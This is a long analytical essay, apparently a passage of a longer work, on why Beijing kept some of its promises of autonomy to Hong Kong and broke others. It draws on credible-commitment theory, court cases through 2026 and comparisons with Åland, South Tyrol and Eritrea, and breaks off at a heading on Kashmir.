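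*When Political Fear Trumps Rights*, an opinion article in E-International Relations, suggests that the government kept the bill narrow for fear of drawing Beijing back into a dispute with the courts, as in 1999. It offers little evidence for this, and legislators' conservative views are enough to explain the vote. Elected legislatures elsewhere have also resisted such rulings. When Taiwan's constitutional court set a similar two-year deadline in 2017, it ruled that same-sex couples could marry if the legislature missed it, a fallback that Hong Kong's court did not provide.

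The government then said it would look at administrative measures. In January 2026 a Chinese University researcher doubted that these could carry out the judgment, because partners' rights involve so many areas of law, according to HK01's *中大研究：起底罪等七新法例未涵保障同性伴侶 差別待遇擴大*, a Hong Kong news report on a study of the city's statutes. The study found that some recent laws had widened the gap in legal protection between same-sex and opposite-sex couples. For example, the offence of publishing someone's private details to harm their family does not protect a same-sex spouse. One legislator has proposed a register of "contractual partners", but no new bill appears to have followed. More than a year after the deadline, the government still seems to be in breach of the ruling by Hong Kong's highest court.

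Same-sex couples have done better when a court could grant the remedy itself. In November 2024 the Court of Final Appeal unanimously upheld equal rights for same-sex spouses in public housing and inheritance, and officials only had to apply existing rules to more people.

### Where the government still loses

The government still loses planning and administrative cases. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that threw out the environmental approval for public housing on part of a golf course at Fanling, because officials had not consulted the public on new information. According to The Standard's *Govt decides against appeal over Fanling Golf Course housing site ruling* (2026), the government accepted the ruling, although it had made housing one of its priorities.

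Some defendants in politically sensitive cases have won too. In June 2023 the highest court quashed the conviction of Bao Choy, a journalist who had used the public vehicle register to investigate the Yuen Long attack of 2019. In March 2025 it quashed the convictions of Chow and two other Alliance members for refusing to give information to the national security police. Prosecutors had called the Alliance a foreign agent but blacked out their evidence for this, and the judges held that this made the trial unfair. This ruling is the clearest case since 2020 of a Hong Kong court limiting the security police. All three had already served their sentences, and Chow stayed in jail on the subversion charge.

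Defendants have usually lost when they argued that freedom of expression or association outweighed a security or public order law. In June 2026 the highest court upheld the ban on urging people to boycott elections, finding it a proportionate response to "organised campaigns" after the 2019 unrest (Brian Wong, *Hong Kong's top court rejects challenge to law*, 2026). In September Cardinal Joseph Zen and four others lost their appeal against convictions over an unregistered fund for arrested protesters (ABC News, *Hong Kong court upholds convictions of Cardinal Joseph Zen and others*, 2026).

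The most visible change in the courts is that they now defer more to the government on national security. In July 2023 a High Court judge refused to ban the protest song "Glory to Hong Kong", partly because he worried about the effect on free speech and doubted a ban would achieve much. In May 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that judges should defer to the executive's assessment of what national security requires unless they have good reason not to.

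## Why the autonomy lasted for two decades and then shrank

Beijing could amend, interpret and override Hong Kong's Basic Law from the first day of Chinese rule, but for most of two decades it used these powers sparingly. Its legal powers barely changed in that time, so they cannot explain why it tightened control when it did. Eric Ip argued that the city's highest court survived because punishing it would have hurt Beijing politically, and other scholars have applied similar reasoning to rulers' promises in general.

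### Credible commitment

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because keeping it will still be in the promisor's interest later. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked why anyone would lend money to a king who could refuse to repay it. England's Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1604 and 1605, for example, the Crown forced its subjects to lend it £111,891, nominally for a year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. Economic historians still disagree about how much of that rise the new constitution caused.

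A ruler can make promises believable by building a record of keeping them, or by accepting rules that leave no room to break those promises. North and Weingast think a good record has seldom been enough, because rulers who fear for their survival stop caring about the future. Medieval kings also seized their lenders' wealth when a bigger source of money appeared, as Edward I of England did to the Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did to the Templars in similar circumstances.

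Hong Kong had to rely almost entirely on Beijing's record. Its legislators could veto changes to the election rules, which was the closest thing it had to Parliament's power over the Crown, but Beijing removed that veto in 2021.

Federations have a similar problem, since the national government usually has the bigger army. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, argue that the rules protecting states or provinces from it survive only if officials at every level gain by following them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. A ruler has little to fear from scattered complaints, but much more if people who usually disagree resist together.

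Scholars of civil war see the same difficulty in peace talks. A weak government may offer a rebellious region autonomy, but the rebels expect the government to take the offer back once it recovers. China was poor when it made its promises to Hong Kong in 1984, and it now has the world's second-largest economy.

### A worked example

Suppose the stronger party can break its promise today for a one-off gain, G. Doing so leads to a loss, L, in every later year, perhaps because investors leave or other governments retaliate. Future losses matter less than present ones, so a loss next year counts as a fraction, d, of the same loss today, a loss in two years counts as d², and so on. Over all future years, the losses add up to d/(1 − d) × L. The stronger party keeps its promise as long as that sum is at least G.

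The numbers here are invented. Let d be 0.9, which makes d/(1 − d) equal to 9. With L = 2 and G = 10, the future losses are worth 18, so the promise holds. There are three ways to break it:

- L falls to 1. The losses are now worth 9, which is less than the gain of 10.
- G rises to 20, while the losses are still worth 18.
- d falls to 0.8. The multiplier drops from 9 to 4 and the losses are worth 8. This is the case of a ruler who fears for his survival.

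The promise to Hong Kong also had an end date. If the yearly losses from breaking it stopped in 2047, fewer would remain to deter a breach as that date approached. With d = 0.9, L = 2 and G = 10, the promise would still hold with eight years left and fail with seven. The deadline alone would therefore explain a breach around 2040, but not one in 2020.

This simple model is easy to abuse because nobody can measure L, G or d for Beijing, so anyone can choose values afterwards that fit what happened. It also treats autonomy as one promise, when China made dozens, on subjects from the currency to the right to strike, each with its own losses and gains. The model is most useful for asking which of the quantities changed, and whether there is any evidence of the change apart from the breach itself.

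### The security bill of 2003

The defeat of Hong Kong's first attempt to pass security laws under Article 23 is the best example of informal enforcement, in which the consequences come from protest, markets or reputation rather than a court. The government introduced its bill in February 2003 and planned to pass it on 9 July. One clause would have let the security secretary ban a local group subordinate to an organisation that the mainland had banned on national security grounds. Another would have let police search some premises without a warrant. Lawyers, journalists and churches objected, and the government made only limited changes.

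The SARS epidemic killed nearly 300 people in the city in the spring of 2003. Unemployment was above 8 per cent, and flats had lost more than half their value since 1997. On 1 July, the sixth anniversary of the handover, 500,000 people marched through the city centre by the organisers' count, or 350,000 by the police's. Many marchers were also angry about the economy and about Tung Chee-hwa, the Chief Executive, so the turnout did not reflect opposition to the bill alone.

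It took both the march and the loss of the Liberal Party's support to stop the bill. On 5 July Tung offered to drop both clauses and to allow a public-interest defence for people accused of disclosing secrets, but he kept to the timetable. The Liberals, a business party that normally supported the government, held eight of the 60 seats in the Legislative Council. Their leader, James Tien, had just returned from Beijing with the message that Hong Kong could decide the timing. He resigned from Tung's cabinet on the evening of 6 July and called for a delay. Without the Liberals, the government did not have the votes. Tung postponed the bill within hours, his security secretary resigned later that month, and he withdrew the bill on 5 September.

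This is close to what Weingast describes. Democrats and business people, who disagreed about most things, opposed the same bill at the same time, and they could stop it in the legislature. Beijing could have imposed a law through Annex III, as it did in 2020, but it gave way. William Overholt (2019) writes in *Hong Kong: The Rise and Fall of "One Country, Two Systems"* that Beijing "reluctantly deferred" both this bill and the compulsory patriotic education course of 2012. Overholt is a Harvard researcher and former banker who advised business groups in Hong Kong before the handover.

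Beijing also responded by opening the mainland market further to Hong Kong companies and letting more mainland tourists visit, which helped the economy recover. In April 2004 it took control of whether the city could begin to change its election rules. That year two well-connected people from Shanghai asked Overholt how the new leadership should deal with the city. He advised sending one of China's top two leaders to speak at the next 1 July event. They told him neither would come, and that the vice president had instead flown to Shenzhen, on the mainland side of the border, and called Hong Kong's political leaders over to speak with him.

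Informal enforcement worked once more in 2019, when protest forced the Hong Kong government to give up its extradition bill. But by the end of that year Beijing had seen the city's government fail to pass both a security law and an extradition law, and its own supporters lose the district elections. Each success for the protesters gave Beijing more reason to stop relying on local politicians. In the model's terms, the protests increased both the penalty for breaking the promise and the gain from breaking it.

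The conditions that led the government to withdraw its security bill in 2003 no longer exist. Candidates for the legislature must pass vetting, so a party cannot easily desert the government on such a bill. People also find it harder to learn what others think. According to the UK Government's report of October 2025, the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute, which had run regular surveys since 1992, suspended its self-funded surveys in February 2025 after national security police questioned its president. The same month, taxi drivers called off a five-day strike over unlicensed ride-hailing after the Chief Executive warned that people with "ulterior motives" might hijack it.

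### Hong Kong's share of China's economy

A common explanation is that China stopped needing Hong Kong. In the 1980s the city supplied 30 to 40 per cent of China's foreign exchange earnings, a figure quoted by Denis Chang (1988), a Hong Kong barrister, in *The Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region*. Later the mainland grew much faster than the city. World Bank figures for total output, at current exchange rates, give roughly this series:

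| Year | Hong Kong's output as a share of mainland China's |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 27% |
| 1997 | 18% |
| 2003 | 10% |
| 2010 | 4% |
| 2014 | 3% |
| 2019 | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 2% |

If L depended on the city's share of output, L fell by about nine-tenths in three decades. The mainland's own exports and ports had become a much larger source of foreign money, so its position clearly resembled that of North and Weingast's medieval kings.

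There is good evidence that Beijing weighed economic costs in the 1990s. In April 1995 it had still not agreed how Hong Kong's highest court would work after the handover, and Premier Li Peng had said the decision would wait until after 1997. A group of Hong Kong business leaders went to Beijing to warn him that legal uncertainty could cause a crash. Overholt, who was there and by his own account argued hardest, recalls that Li told them to build roads and ports and leave the courts to him. The next morning a Beijing newspaper reported that the premier wanted an early decision on the court. Britain and China agreed on the court that June.

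But the timing doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation. Most of the fall came between 1993 and 2010, yet Overholt thinks China "scrupulously honored" its promises from 1997 to 2015. The share hardly moved between 2014 and 2019, when control tightened. At most, the city's declining weight let China accept the consequences of a breach, and something else then prompted it.

Hong Kong's share of China's output is also a poor measure of what Beijing would lose, because the mainland does not let money move freely across its borders and its companies still use the city to raise foreign capital. Hong Kong was about as useful for that purpose in 2020 as it had been ten years earlier.

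Hong Kong's companies also came to depend more on the mainland. As they earned more there, they had more to lose by offending Beijing. *Fortune* (2014) reported that prominent business people had joined in criticizing the democracy campaign, and that two large British banks had pulled their advertising from *Apple Daily*, apparently under pressure from Beijing. The business party that brought down the 2003 bill would have found it harder to do the same a decade later.

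### The security threat

Beijing says it had no choice but to act because Hong Kong, which still had no Article 23 laws, became dangerous in 2019. In the model, this is a rise in G, the gain from taking control.

This explains the timing of the 2020 law better than the economic series does, and events before the law support it. Candidates who favoured independence won seats in 2016, opposition figures lobbied for foreign sanctions, and in 2020 the opposition had a real chance of winning the legislature and forcing out the Chief Executive. Beijing had similar worries in 1989, when many people in Hong Kong supported the demonstrators in Beijing. After the army crushed the demonstrations, the drafters of the Basic Law added subversion and ties with foreign political organisations to Article 23.

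Public disorder does not explain what came before 2019. Beijing claimed "comprehensive jurisdiction" and restricted the choice of candidates for Chief Executive in 2014, before the large street protests began. The people in Overholt's examples did not threaten public order either. He dates the decisive change to the 2015 disappearance of five people connected with a Hong Kong bookseller that sold gossip about Chinese leaders. He adds the removal of the billionaire Xiao Jianhua from a Hong Kong hotel to the mainland in 2017, and the Hong Kong government's refusal in 2018 to renew the visa of a *Financial Times* editor who had chaired a talk by Andy Chan, the leader of a small pro-independence party. (Overholt mistakenly names the speaker as Joshua Wong.)

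It also does not explain why the tightening continued after the threat had gone. Beijing rewrote the election rules in 2021, after the mass protests had ended. If the missing Article 23 laws had been the problem, the 2024 security ordinance, which supplied them, should have ended the tightening, but the government has since added further police powers and offences.

Overholt sympathised with the values of the 2014 protests but found the students he met on the street badly informed. He rejects the claim that foreigners were behind the 2019 marches, asking how the United States or Taiwan could have paid a million people to march. He says local scholars found that most of the money came from protesters' families, friends and middle-class sympathisers, though he thinks some wealthy individuals may have subsidised violence. In 2004 he had told his Shanghai visitors that the leadership was wrong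 to see an independence movement in Hong Kong, because in 16 years there he had met only one person who showed any interest in independence. By 2016 there was such a movement. Beijing's supporters can say this proved its fears right, while its critics can say its refusals helped to create the movement. The critics' reading fits the order of events better, since independence became a serious cause only after Beijing had ruled out open nominations in 2014.

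### Whether Beijing ever intended full autonomy

Many critics think that Beijing never meant to give Hong Kong real autonomy and only waited until it was strong enough to take it back. Their best evidence is the Basic Law, because its drafters left every final power with Beijing. China's behaviour in the 1983 currency crisis also fits this view. On 24 September, with the talks with Britain deadlocked, the Hong Kong dollar fell to 9.6 to the US dollar, down 12.9 per cent in 48 hours, and shoppers hoarded rice. One economist, cited by Chang, estimated that China lost about US$1.1 billion in the city during the 1982–83 crisis. China lent money to steady the markets but would not give way on sovereignty. Premier Zhao Ziyang reportedly said, "No country can put prosperity ahead of sovereignty."

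Beijing passed up many chances to restrict Hong Kong's autonomy, however, which suggests it was not only waiting for one. It let the 2001 ruling on children born in the city stand, and it let the 2003 security bill die. According to Overholt, Deng wanted the arrangement to succeed because he hoped that by 2047 Taiwan would have seen China keep its word in Hong Kong and would accept the same terms. Beijing therefore had something to lose by breaking its promise, at least while Taiwan might be persuaded. It had little left to lose by January 2020, when Taiwan's voters re-elected a president who had campaigned against the formula.

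Beijing and its critics meant different things by autonomy. Beijing never offered Hong Kong the right to choose a government hostile to the Communist Party, and Deng said so in 1984. It did promise free speech, a free press and independent courts, and it kept that promise for nearly two decades before breaking it. The critics are right about elections but much less so about the rest.

The three explanations focus on Hong Kong and largely leave out who was in charge in Beijing. The claim of comprehensive jurisdiction, the booksellers' disappearance and the 2020 law all came under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in November 2012. In the same years, his government jailed human rights lawyers and tightened its control of universities and the press on the mainland. Overholt observes that China's top leaders rise through long careers in the provinces that teach them nothing about Hong Kong,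 and that Beijing never created a way for them to learn. A leader who saw threats to the Party in many places would have valued control of Hong Kong more, even if nothing in the city had changed.

The most likely explanation combines these causes. As Hong Kong became less important to China's economy and hope of winning over Taiwan faded, Beijing had less to lose by breaching the city's autonomy. It also had more to gain, first under a more controlling leadership and then after the events of 2019. Nobody can say with confidence how much each cause contributed, because most of the changes came within a few years of each other and Beijing's internal discussions are secret.

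### What Beijing left alone

Beijing kept some of its promises. The Basic Law guarantees Hong Kong its own finances and taxes, a convertible currency backed entirely by foreign reserves, the free movement of capital, and the status of a free port and separate customs territory. In the 2024 essay *Freedom in Hong Kong*, the economist Rabushka, who advised on these articles in 1989, calls them the best set of free-market rules that any country has adopted.

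The Hong Kong dollar is still tied to the US dollar at the rate of about 7.80 that the colonial government set in October 1983 to end a currency crisis. In early May 2025 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority sold about HK$129 billion to stop the currency from rising above its permitted band, and over the summer it bought most of that back to stop it from falling below. Unlike the mainland's currency, the Hong Kong dollar is not subject to capital controls.

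In April 2025, China answered American tariffs with tariffs of up to 125 per cent on American goods, but Hong Kong imposed none. The United States applied the same tariff rates to Hong Kong's exports as to the mainland's, so it disregarded the city's separate customs status more openly than Beijing did.

Hong Kong passed its own minimum tax on multinational companies in June 2025. A week earlier, China had chosen the city for the signing of a treaty creating an international mediation body, which is now headquartered there. Foreign companies still sue each other in Hong Kong's courts and write Hong Kong law into their contracts.

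New share listings in Hong Kong raised more than US$35 billion in 2025, much of it for mainland companies. Britain criticised the city's political record in its reports of October 2025 and March 2026, but found in both that Hong Kong still ran its own economic, monetary and financial affairs.

Beijing would lose the most, and gain very little, by breaking its promises on the free movement of money and the currency board. It needs a place where mainland companies can raise money that moves freely, and a currency board does not threaten its control over who governs Hong Kong. Press freedom and contested elections threaten the Party more and bring it less money. Neither the simple view that China no longer needs Hong Kong nor the view that it always meant to absorb the city can explain why Beijing has treated these financial and political promises differently.

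Since 2020 Beijing has divided Hong Kong's legal system, with designated judges for security cases and ordinary ones for commercial disputes, and most investors seem to accept the division. People once commonly argued that Beijing would have to preserve the whole system for the sake of business, assuming that the rule of law could not be divided. ChinaFile's *Beijing Is Weakening Hong Kong's Rule of Law* (2017), an essay by the legal scholar Alvin Cheung, traces the persistence of this argument and quotes a 2013 speech in which the city's justice secretary called a legal services hub "in the best interest of Hong Kong and indeed the Mainland".

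The separation is not complete. Overholt reports that during the 2019 protests the authorities pressed companies, including the airline Cathay Pacific, to police what their employees posted online. In March 2025 the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison agreed to sell ports on the Panama Canal to a group led by the American firm BlackRock. Although no Hong Kong law barred the sale, Beijing's office for Hong Kong affairs republished newspaper commentaries calling it a betrayal of China, and mainland regulators announced a review.

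Politics also hurt the economy. The city's main share index fell every year from 2020 to 2023, although the pandemic and the mainland's property slump probably contributed more to the fall than politics did. The index rose strongly in 2024 and 2025 but was still below its level at the end of 2019.

### Forecasts made before 1997

The accuracy of predictions made about Hong Kong before the handover depends partly on the year in which they are checked. In June 1995 Fortune put "The Death of Hong Kong" on its cover. In 2007 the magazine admitted that it had been wrong, but by 2014 it was reporting that "one country, two systems" had begun to collapse. Yiu-chung Wong (2000), a Hong Kong political scientist, had already complained in *Hong Kong: 'Captive Colony'* that another writer had withdrawn a gloomy prediction of the mid-1990s too early. Wong thought events since the handover were proving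 that prediction right.

Overholt was one of the best-informed optimists. In 1971 he studied China's record of honouring its commitments, for American officials preparing President Nixon's visit, and found it "impeccable". He relied on that record for decades. In the 1990s he also attacked Western newspapers for reporting that 64,000 people had left Hong Kong in one year without mentioning that 80,000 had moved in, figures he gives from memory. He was right about the economy, and he was right about politics for some 18 years. In 2019 he conceded that China was no longer keeping its promises.

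He seems to have erred because he studied mainly China's promises to other governments. He mentions in a footnote that the Party has always dishonoured its own constitution, but calls that a special situation. But the Basic Law was also a domestic law, which the Party's own legislature had written. Tibet was a closer precedent. Beijing promised the region autonomy in 1951, and within a decade it had crushed a revolt and abolished the Tibetan government.

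Chang was more accurate about the law. In 1988 he warned that Beijing might reinterpret the words "autonomy" and "election". He also noted that if the Standing Committee kept full power to interpret the Basic Law, it could supervise Hong Kong's internal affairs. In December 1999 the city's highest court accepted that the committee had this power of interpretation. Chang's test was to watch whether Beijing chose more control or less whenever the text left it a choice. By that test, the 2004 decision on election rules was an early warning. But he also thought that only a "full and generous" implementation would keep the city prosperous, which has so far proved wrong. If Beijing had shared his belief, it would have had a much stronger reason to keep its political promises.

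The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Newman and the economist Alvin Rabushka made the most formal forecast, in books published in 1985 and 1996. They used Bueno de Mesquita's computer model of bargaining. Experts estimate how much influence each party has, what it wants and how much it cares about the issue, and the program calculates where the parties will probably settle. According to Rabushka, the model predicted that Hong Kong would lose personal freedom fairly quickly despite the promised autonomy, but that its free market would survive.

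The 1996 book got the direction right, and its distinction between personal and economic freedom was an insight that most optimists and pessimists missed. It also predicted that journalists would censor themselves. In a 2025 survey by the city's Foreign Correspondents' Club, 65 per cent of respondents said they had done so in the previous 18 months, according to the UK Government, though only 69 of the club's 334 members replied.

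The predicted speed of the decline was wrong, or at least too vague to score. By Overholt's dating, the decline was not quick, since it began 30 years after the first book. Rabushka says the economic forecast came out "exactly", but FEE's *Red Flag Over Hong Kong* (1997), a review of the second book, lists some loss of market freedom among the book's predictions. Rabushka also supports his claim with an index of economic freedom that ranks Hong Kong first in the world, but he worked on the index's early design.

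Reviewers at the time were unimpressed by the book. The Spectator (1996) objected that computer predictions "tend to write people out of the script", and that the people of Hong Kong were free and wished to stay free. That objection is supported by the events of 2003 but not by those of 2020. Sheehan, in *Statements of the bleedin' obvious passed off as prophecy*, complained that some of the book's forecasts were almost certain to come true, such as a period of uncertainty in China after Deng.

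The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has tested the predictions of political experts, objected more generally that a high success rate means little unless one also knows how often the method predicts things that do not happen. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replied that he had published hundreds of forecasts before the outcomes were known. He also cited a former CIA analyst who found that the model was exactly right about 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as the experts who had supplied its data. That record is respectable, but it is little help in judging a single forecast for one city over 50 years. In 1985, an undated prediction that a one-party state would eventually restrict a free press would have been very likely to come true.

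Rabushka is more cautious about the next deadline. Asking whether the free-market rules will survive as 2047 approaches, he writes: "That's anyone's guess."

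## Whether written autonomy matters without an independent enforcer

Beijing has kept its promises on money and trade but broken several on politics, and no court or foreign government could stop it. One could conclude that the written guarantee never mattered. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of this view in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He accepted that subjects therefore could not hold a sovereign to an agreement, because any judge with the power to punish the sovereign would be the real sovereign.

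### The sceptical argument

Applied to Hong Kong, the argument has four steps:

1. A guarantee binds the party that gives it only if someone else can make a breach costly.
2. In Hong Kong, Beijing held every formal means of enforcing the guarantee.
3. So the text had no force of its own.
4. So texts of this kind are worthless.

*Autonomy in Hong Kong may mean less in practice than in theory*, a Deakin University commentary written after Carrie Lam became Chief Executive in 2017, defends something close to the first three steps. It argues that a legal guarantee counts only to the extent that the body ruling on it is independent, and that China's legal system ultimately answers to the political leadership. It concludes that the city's autonomy will remain "only as good as the central government chooses to allow it to be". Events after 2019 support that judgment.

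Beijing would accept much of this. In its 2014 white paper, it said that Hong Kong's autonomy comes solely from the central leadership's authorisation. It disagrees with the sceptics mainly in maintaining that it has kept its word.

The argument that written autonomy is worthless without an independent enforcer assumes that only formal enforcement can impose consequences for a breach. It also assumes that a text with no force of its own cannot strengthen pressure from elsewhere, yet a receipt helps a customer complain even though it cannot make the shop give a refund.

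### Costs without a court

If a binding guarantee is one that holds even when the giver wants to break it, it is hard to deny that it needs an enforcer other than the giver. That enforcer can be part of the same state, as when a government loses a case in its own supreme court and obeys the ruling. Hong Kong's courts held the city's government to its promises in this way many times, but they could not do the same to Beijing.

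Beijing held nearly every formal means of enforcing Hong Kong's autonomy. Hong Kong's legislators had a formal veto over changes to the election rules and used it in 2005 and 2015, but Beijing removed it in 2021. The United States could use its 1992 law on the city's trade status to make a breach more expensive, but it could not order Beijing to comply.

Most of the consequences Beijing faced were informal, such as the march and the party defection that stopped the security bill in 2003. Elsewhere, the most serious informal consequence of ending a region's autonomy has been rebellion. In *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism*, Siroky and Cuffe studied 324 ethnic groups in more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. Earlier researchers had mostly compared autonomous groups with all others and got contradictory results. Siroky and Cuffe split the others into groups that had never had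 autonomy and groups that had lost it. Groups that had lost autonomy were much more likely to try to secede than groups that still had it or had never had it.

They suggest several reasons. People resent the loss of status, and the leaders and organisations that grew up under autonomy are still there to use that resentment. The government also finds it harder to calm things with a new offer because it has just broken its last promise. Kosovo had full autonomy within Yugoslavia from 1974 until Serbia's leader Slobodan Milošević revoked it in 1990. Organisations from the autonomous years then supported a peaceful campaign and later a guerrilla army. Sudan's government gave the south autonomy in the early 1970s to end a civil war and dismantled it in 1983. The south went back to war and became independent in 2011.

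Some of this pattern may be reverse causation, since governments are most likely to revoke autonomy where they already fear secession. The researchers used statistical methods meant to correct for this and still found the effect. But the prospect of revolt did not deter Belgrade and Khartoum from revoking autonomy.

Beijing was also unlikely to fear such a revolt in Hong Kong, a dense city with no armed movement and no friendly state across the border. It acted against the organisations that Siroky and Cuffe expect to survive. Within six years of the 2020 security law, the main opposition parties, the largest independent trade union federation and the best-known opposition newspaper had all closed, and many of their leaders were in prison or abroad.

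### Warning, delay and false comfort

A written promise might still matter in at least three ways. People can use it to agree on when a government has gone too far. It might make the stronger party wait. It might also do harm by persuading the weaker party to give up better protection.

If a text works as a warning, people should react more strongly to acts that break a clear clause than to equally harmful acts that do not. Foreign governments behaved somewhat like this. Britain cited China's breach of the Joint Declaration to justify its visa route, and offered nothing similar to the human rights lawyers whom China jailed on the mainland. Britain would probably have done something for Hong Kong anyway because of its history there, but the treaty gave it a legal ground for objecting.

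The evidence from inside Hong Kong is weaker. The largest protests were not reactions to clear breaches of the Basic Law. The government introduced the 2003 security bill because Article 23 required such a law, and no clause expressly forbade the 2019 extradition bill. The marchers were defending the separation between the city's legal system and the mainland's. The Basic Law describes that separation, but residents also knew it from experience and would probably have defended it without having read the text.

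*Why Hong Kong still matters*, a post on the Leiden Law Blog, argues that legal language matters because excluded communities can use it to organise and attract attention abroad, and because even great powers have to invoke it to look legitimate. Beijing's conduct partly supports this. In 2020 it took care to follow the Article 18 procedure for its security law, which it would not have needed to do if it thought the Basic Law was worthless. But the procedure did not protect anyone, and it may have made the security law easier to defend.

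Written autonomy could matter without an independent enforcer if it led the stronger party to wait or take a slower route. Article 23 of the Basic Law leaves security legislation to Hong Kong, and after the city failed to pass it in 2003, Beijing waited 17 years before acting itself. This is consistent with the text having delayed Beijing, but also with the simpler explanation that Beijing saw no urgent need to act until 2019. Records of officials who wanted to act earlier but dropped the idea because of the Basic Law would help settle the question, but no such records are public.

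Even a small effect of this kind could matter a lot. If the stronger party has a 10 per cent chance of breaking its promise in any given year, the promise lasts ten years on average (1 divided by 0.1). If a text cuts the yearly chance to 5 per cent, the average doubles to twenty years, even though nobody can enforce the promise. These figures are invented, and real risks change from year to year, but the example shows that a text can be useful even if the promise eventually fails.

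Whether a text has lulled people depends on what they would have done without it. Hong Kong's residents had little to give up in 1984, because Britain told them that the alternative was a handover with no agreement. Many did not trust the text anyway. About 60,000 people a year emigrated in the early 1990s, after the killings in Beijing. In 1990 Britain in effect conceded that a passport reassured people more than the treaty did. It offered full citizenship to 50,000 selected residents and their families, without requiring them to move, in the hope that they would feel safe enough to stay.

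The lulling effect was probably stronger among people who could have left before 1997 but chose to stay. Nobody knows how many of them relied on the Basic Law and how many stayed for work or family.

### Åland

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands between Finland and Sweden, with about 30,000 people. When Finland became independent, the islanders wanted to rejoin Sweden. Finland's parliament offered them autonomy in 1920, but they refused. In June 1921 the Council of the League of Nations gave Finland sovereignty over the islands, and Finland agreed to guarantee their language, culture and customs.

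The current statute, the Parliament of Finland's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (1991), has the entrenchment that Hong Kong's Basic Law lacks. Under section 69, Finland can amend the act, repeal it or make exceptions to it only if the Finnish parliament follows the procedure for constitutional amendments and Åland's parliament approves by two-thirds of the votes cast. This rule is part of the act, so changing it also requires Åland's consent. The veto that Hong Kong's legislators once held had no such protection.

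Finland's president can annul an Åland law only if it exceeds Åland's powers or concerns state security, and must do so within four months, after getting an opinion from the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court also decides conflicts of authority between Finnish and Åland officials.

The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, so Åland's autonomy has lasted 80 years without its original guarantor. In June 2026 a working group's report for the Finnish justice ministry, *Ahvenanmaan itsehallintolain uudistaminen* (Oikeusministeriö 2026), proposed a new autonomy act that would keep the present system for dividing powers and the grounds for the president's veto.

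According to the Leiden Law Blog, autonomy that states design *for* a people is structurally fragile. Åland doesn't fit that view well, because its people rejected the arrangement at first but later came to accept it. Their early grievance may have faded because their parliament had to agree to the present autonomy act.

### South Tyrol

South Tyrol is a mostly German-speaking province that Italy took from Austria after the First World War. In September 1946 the two countries agreed that its German speakers would have equal rights, German-language schools and powers of self-government. According to Camera dei deputati's *Modifiche allo Statuto speciale per il Trentino-Alto Adige/Südtirol* (2025), a research file for Italian legislators, Italy's 1948 autonomy statute put the province into a larger region where German speakers were a minority. Protests followed, Austria took the dispute to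 the UN General Assembly in 1960, and militants attacked power lines and police posts. The two governments negotiated a package of 137 measures, approved in 1969, and a new statute then moved most of the region's powers to the provinces. Austria declared the dispute settled on 11 June 1992.

A day earlier, Austria and Italy had exchanged ratifications of a treaty about the International Court of Justice, according to a report to the Austrian Parliament. Both belonged to a 1957 European convention that sends disputes to the court but excludes those about facts from before the convention took effect. *Joint declaration of Judges Keith and Greenwood*, written in a later case before the court, explains this limit. Because the agreement on South Tyrol was older than the convention, the treaty, signed in 1971, amended the exclusion as between Austria and Italy. Austria could therefore sue in the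 court, as Britain never could over Hong Kong, but it does not seem to have done so.

Austria has stayed involved in other ways. As a party to the 1946 agreement, it can monitor and demand Italy's compliance, according to *Mit dem Pariser Vertrag in die Zukunft* (2006), an article in the provincial government's magazine, *Das Land Südtirol*. When Italy reformed the statute in 2026, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni wrote to Austria's chancellor to explain the changes, the local news site stol.it reported.

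Italy made those changes because South Tyrol had lost powers without any amendment. Peterlini (2025) argues in *Südtirols Autonomie* that Italy's Constitutional Court had gradually curtailed the province's autonomy since the early 2000s. Peterlini used to represent the province in the Italian senate, but the Italian government also accepts in its explanation of the reform that interpretation had reduced the province's room for self-government.

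The reform of Trentino-Alto Adige/Südtirol's statute took effect on 23 June 2026. Previously, the regional and provincial councils could only give a non-binding opinion on changes to the statute. Under the new Article 103 (Senato della Repubblica, *Modifiche allo statuto speciale per il Trentino-Alto Adige/Südtirol*, 2026), the Italian parliament must seek their agreement. If they do not agree within 60 days, parliament can still pass the change by an absolute majority, as long as the change preserves the levels of autonomy already recognised.

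South Tyrol's governor, Arno Kompatscher, overstated the province's protection when he told members of parliament in Vienna, according to stol.it, that future changes would need the provincial parliament's consent. As the Camera dei deputati's researchers point out, a constitutional law needs an absolute majority anyway, so the only real limit on Italy's parliament if it overrides the councils is the duty to keep existing autonomy. In a dispute over what that duty covers, the province would presumably have to go back to the Constitutional Court.

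### Eritrea

Eritrea was an Italian colony until 1941 and then under British administration. In December 1950 the UN General Assembly decided to join it to Ethiopia as a self-governing unit in a federation, which began in September 1952. Eritrea had its own assembly, courts, police and flag. Ethiopia controlled defence, foreign affairs and the currency.

On paper, Eritrea's autonomy was unusually well protected. The UN commissioner who oversaw the drafting of its constitution reported that only the General Assembly could amend or interpret the terms of the federation, and that it could take up any violation. Emperor Haile Selassie's government violated those terms throughout the 1950s. It suppressed opposition newspapers, removed the Eritrean flag and made Amharic the language of government. On 14 November 1962 the Eritrean assembly, under heavy Ethiopian pressure, accepted the end of the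 federation, and Ethiopia made Eritrea a province.

The General Assembly did nothing. Ethiopia was an American ally with a large US communications base in the Eritrean capital, so the most powerful UN member had a reason not to intervene. Eritrean rebels, who had taken up arms in 1961, fought for thirty years before winning independence.

### Jammu and Kashmir

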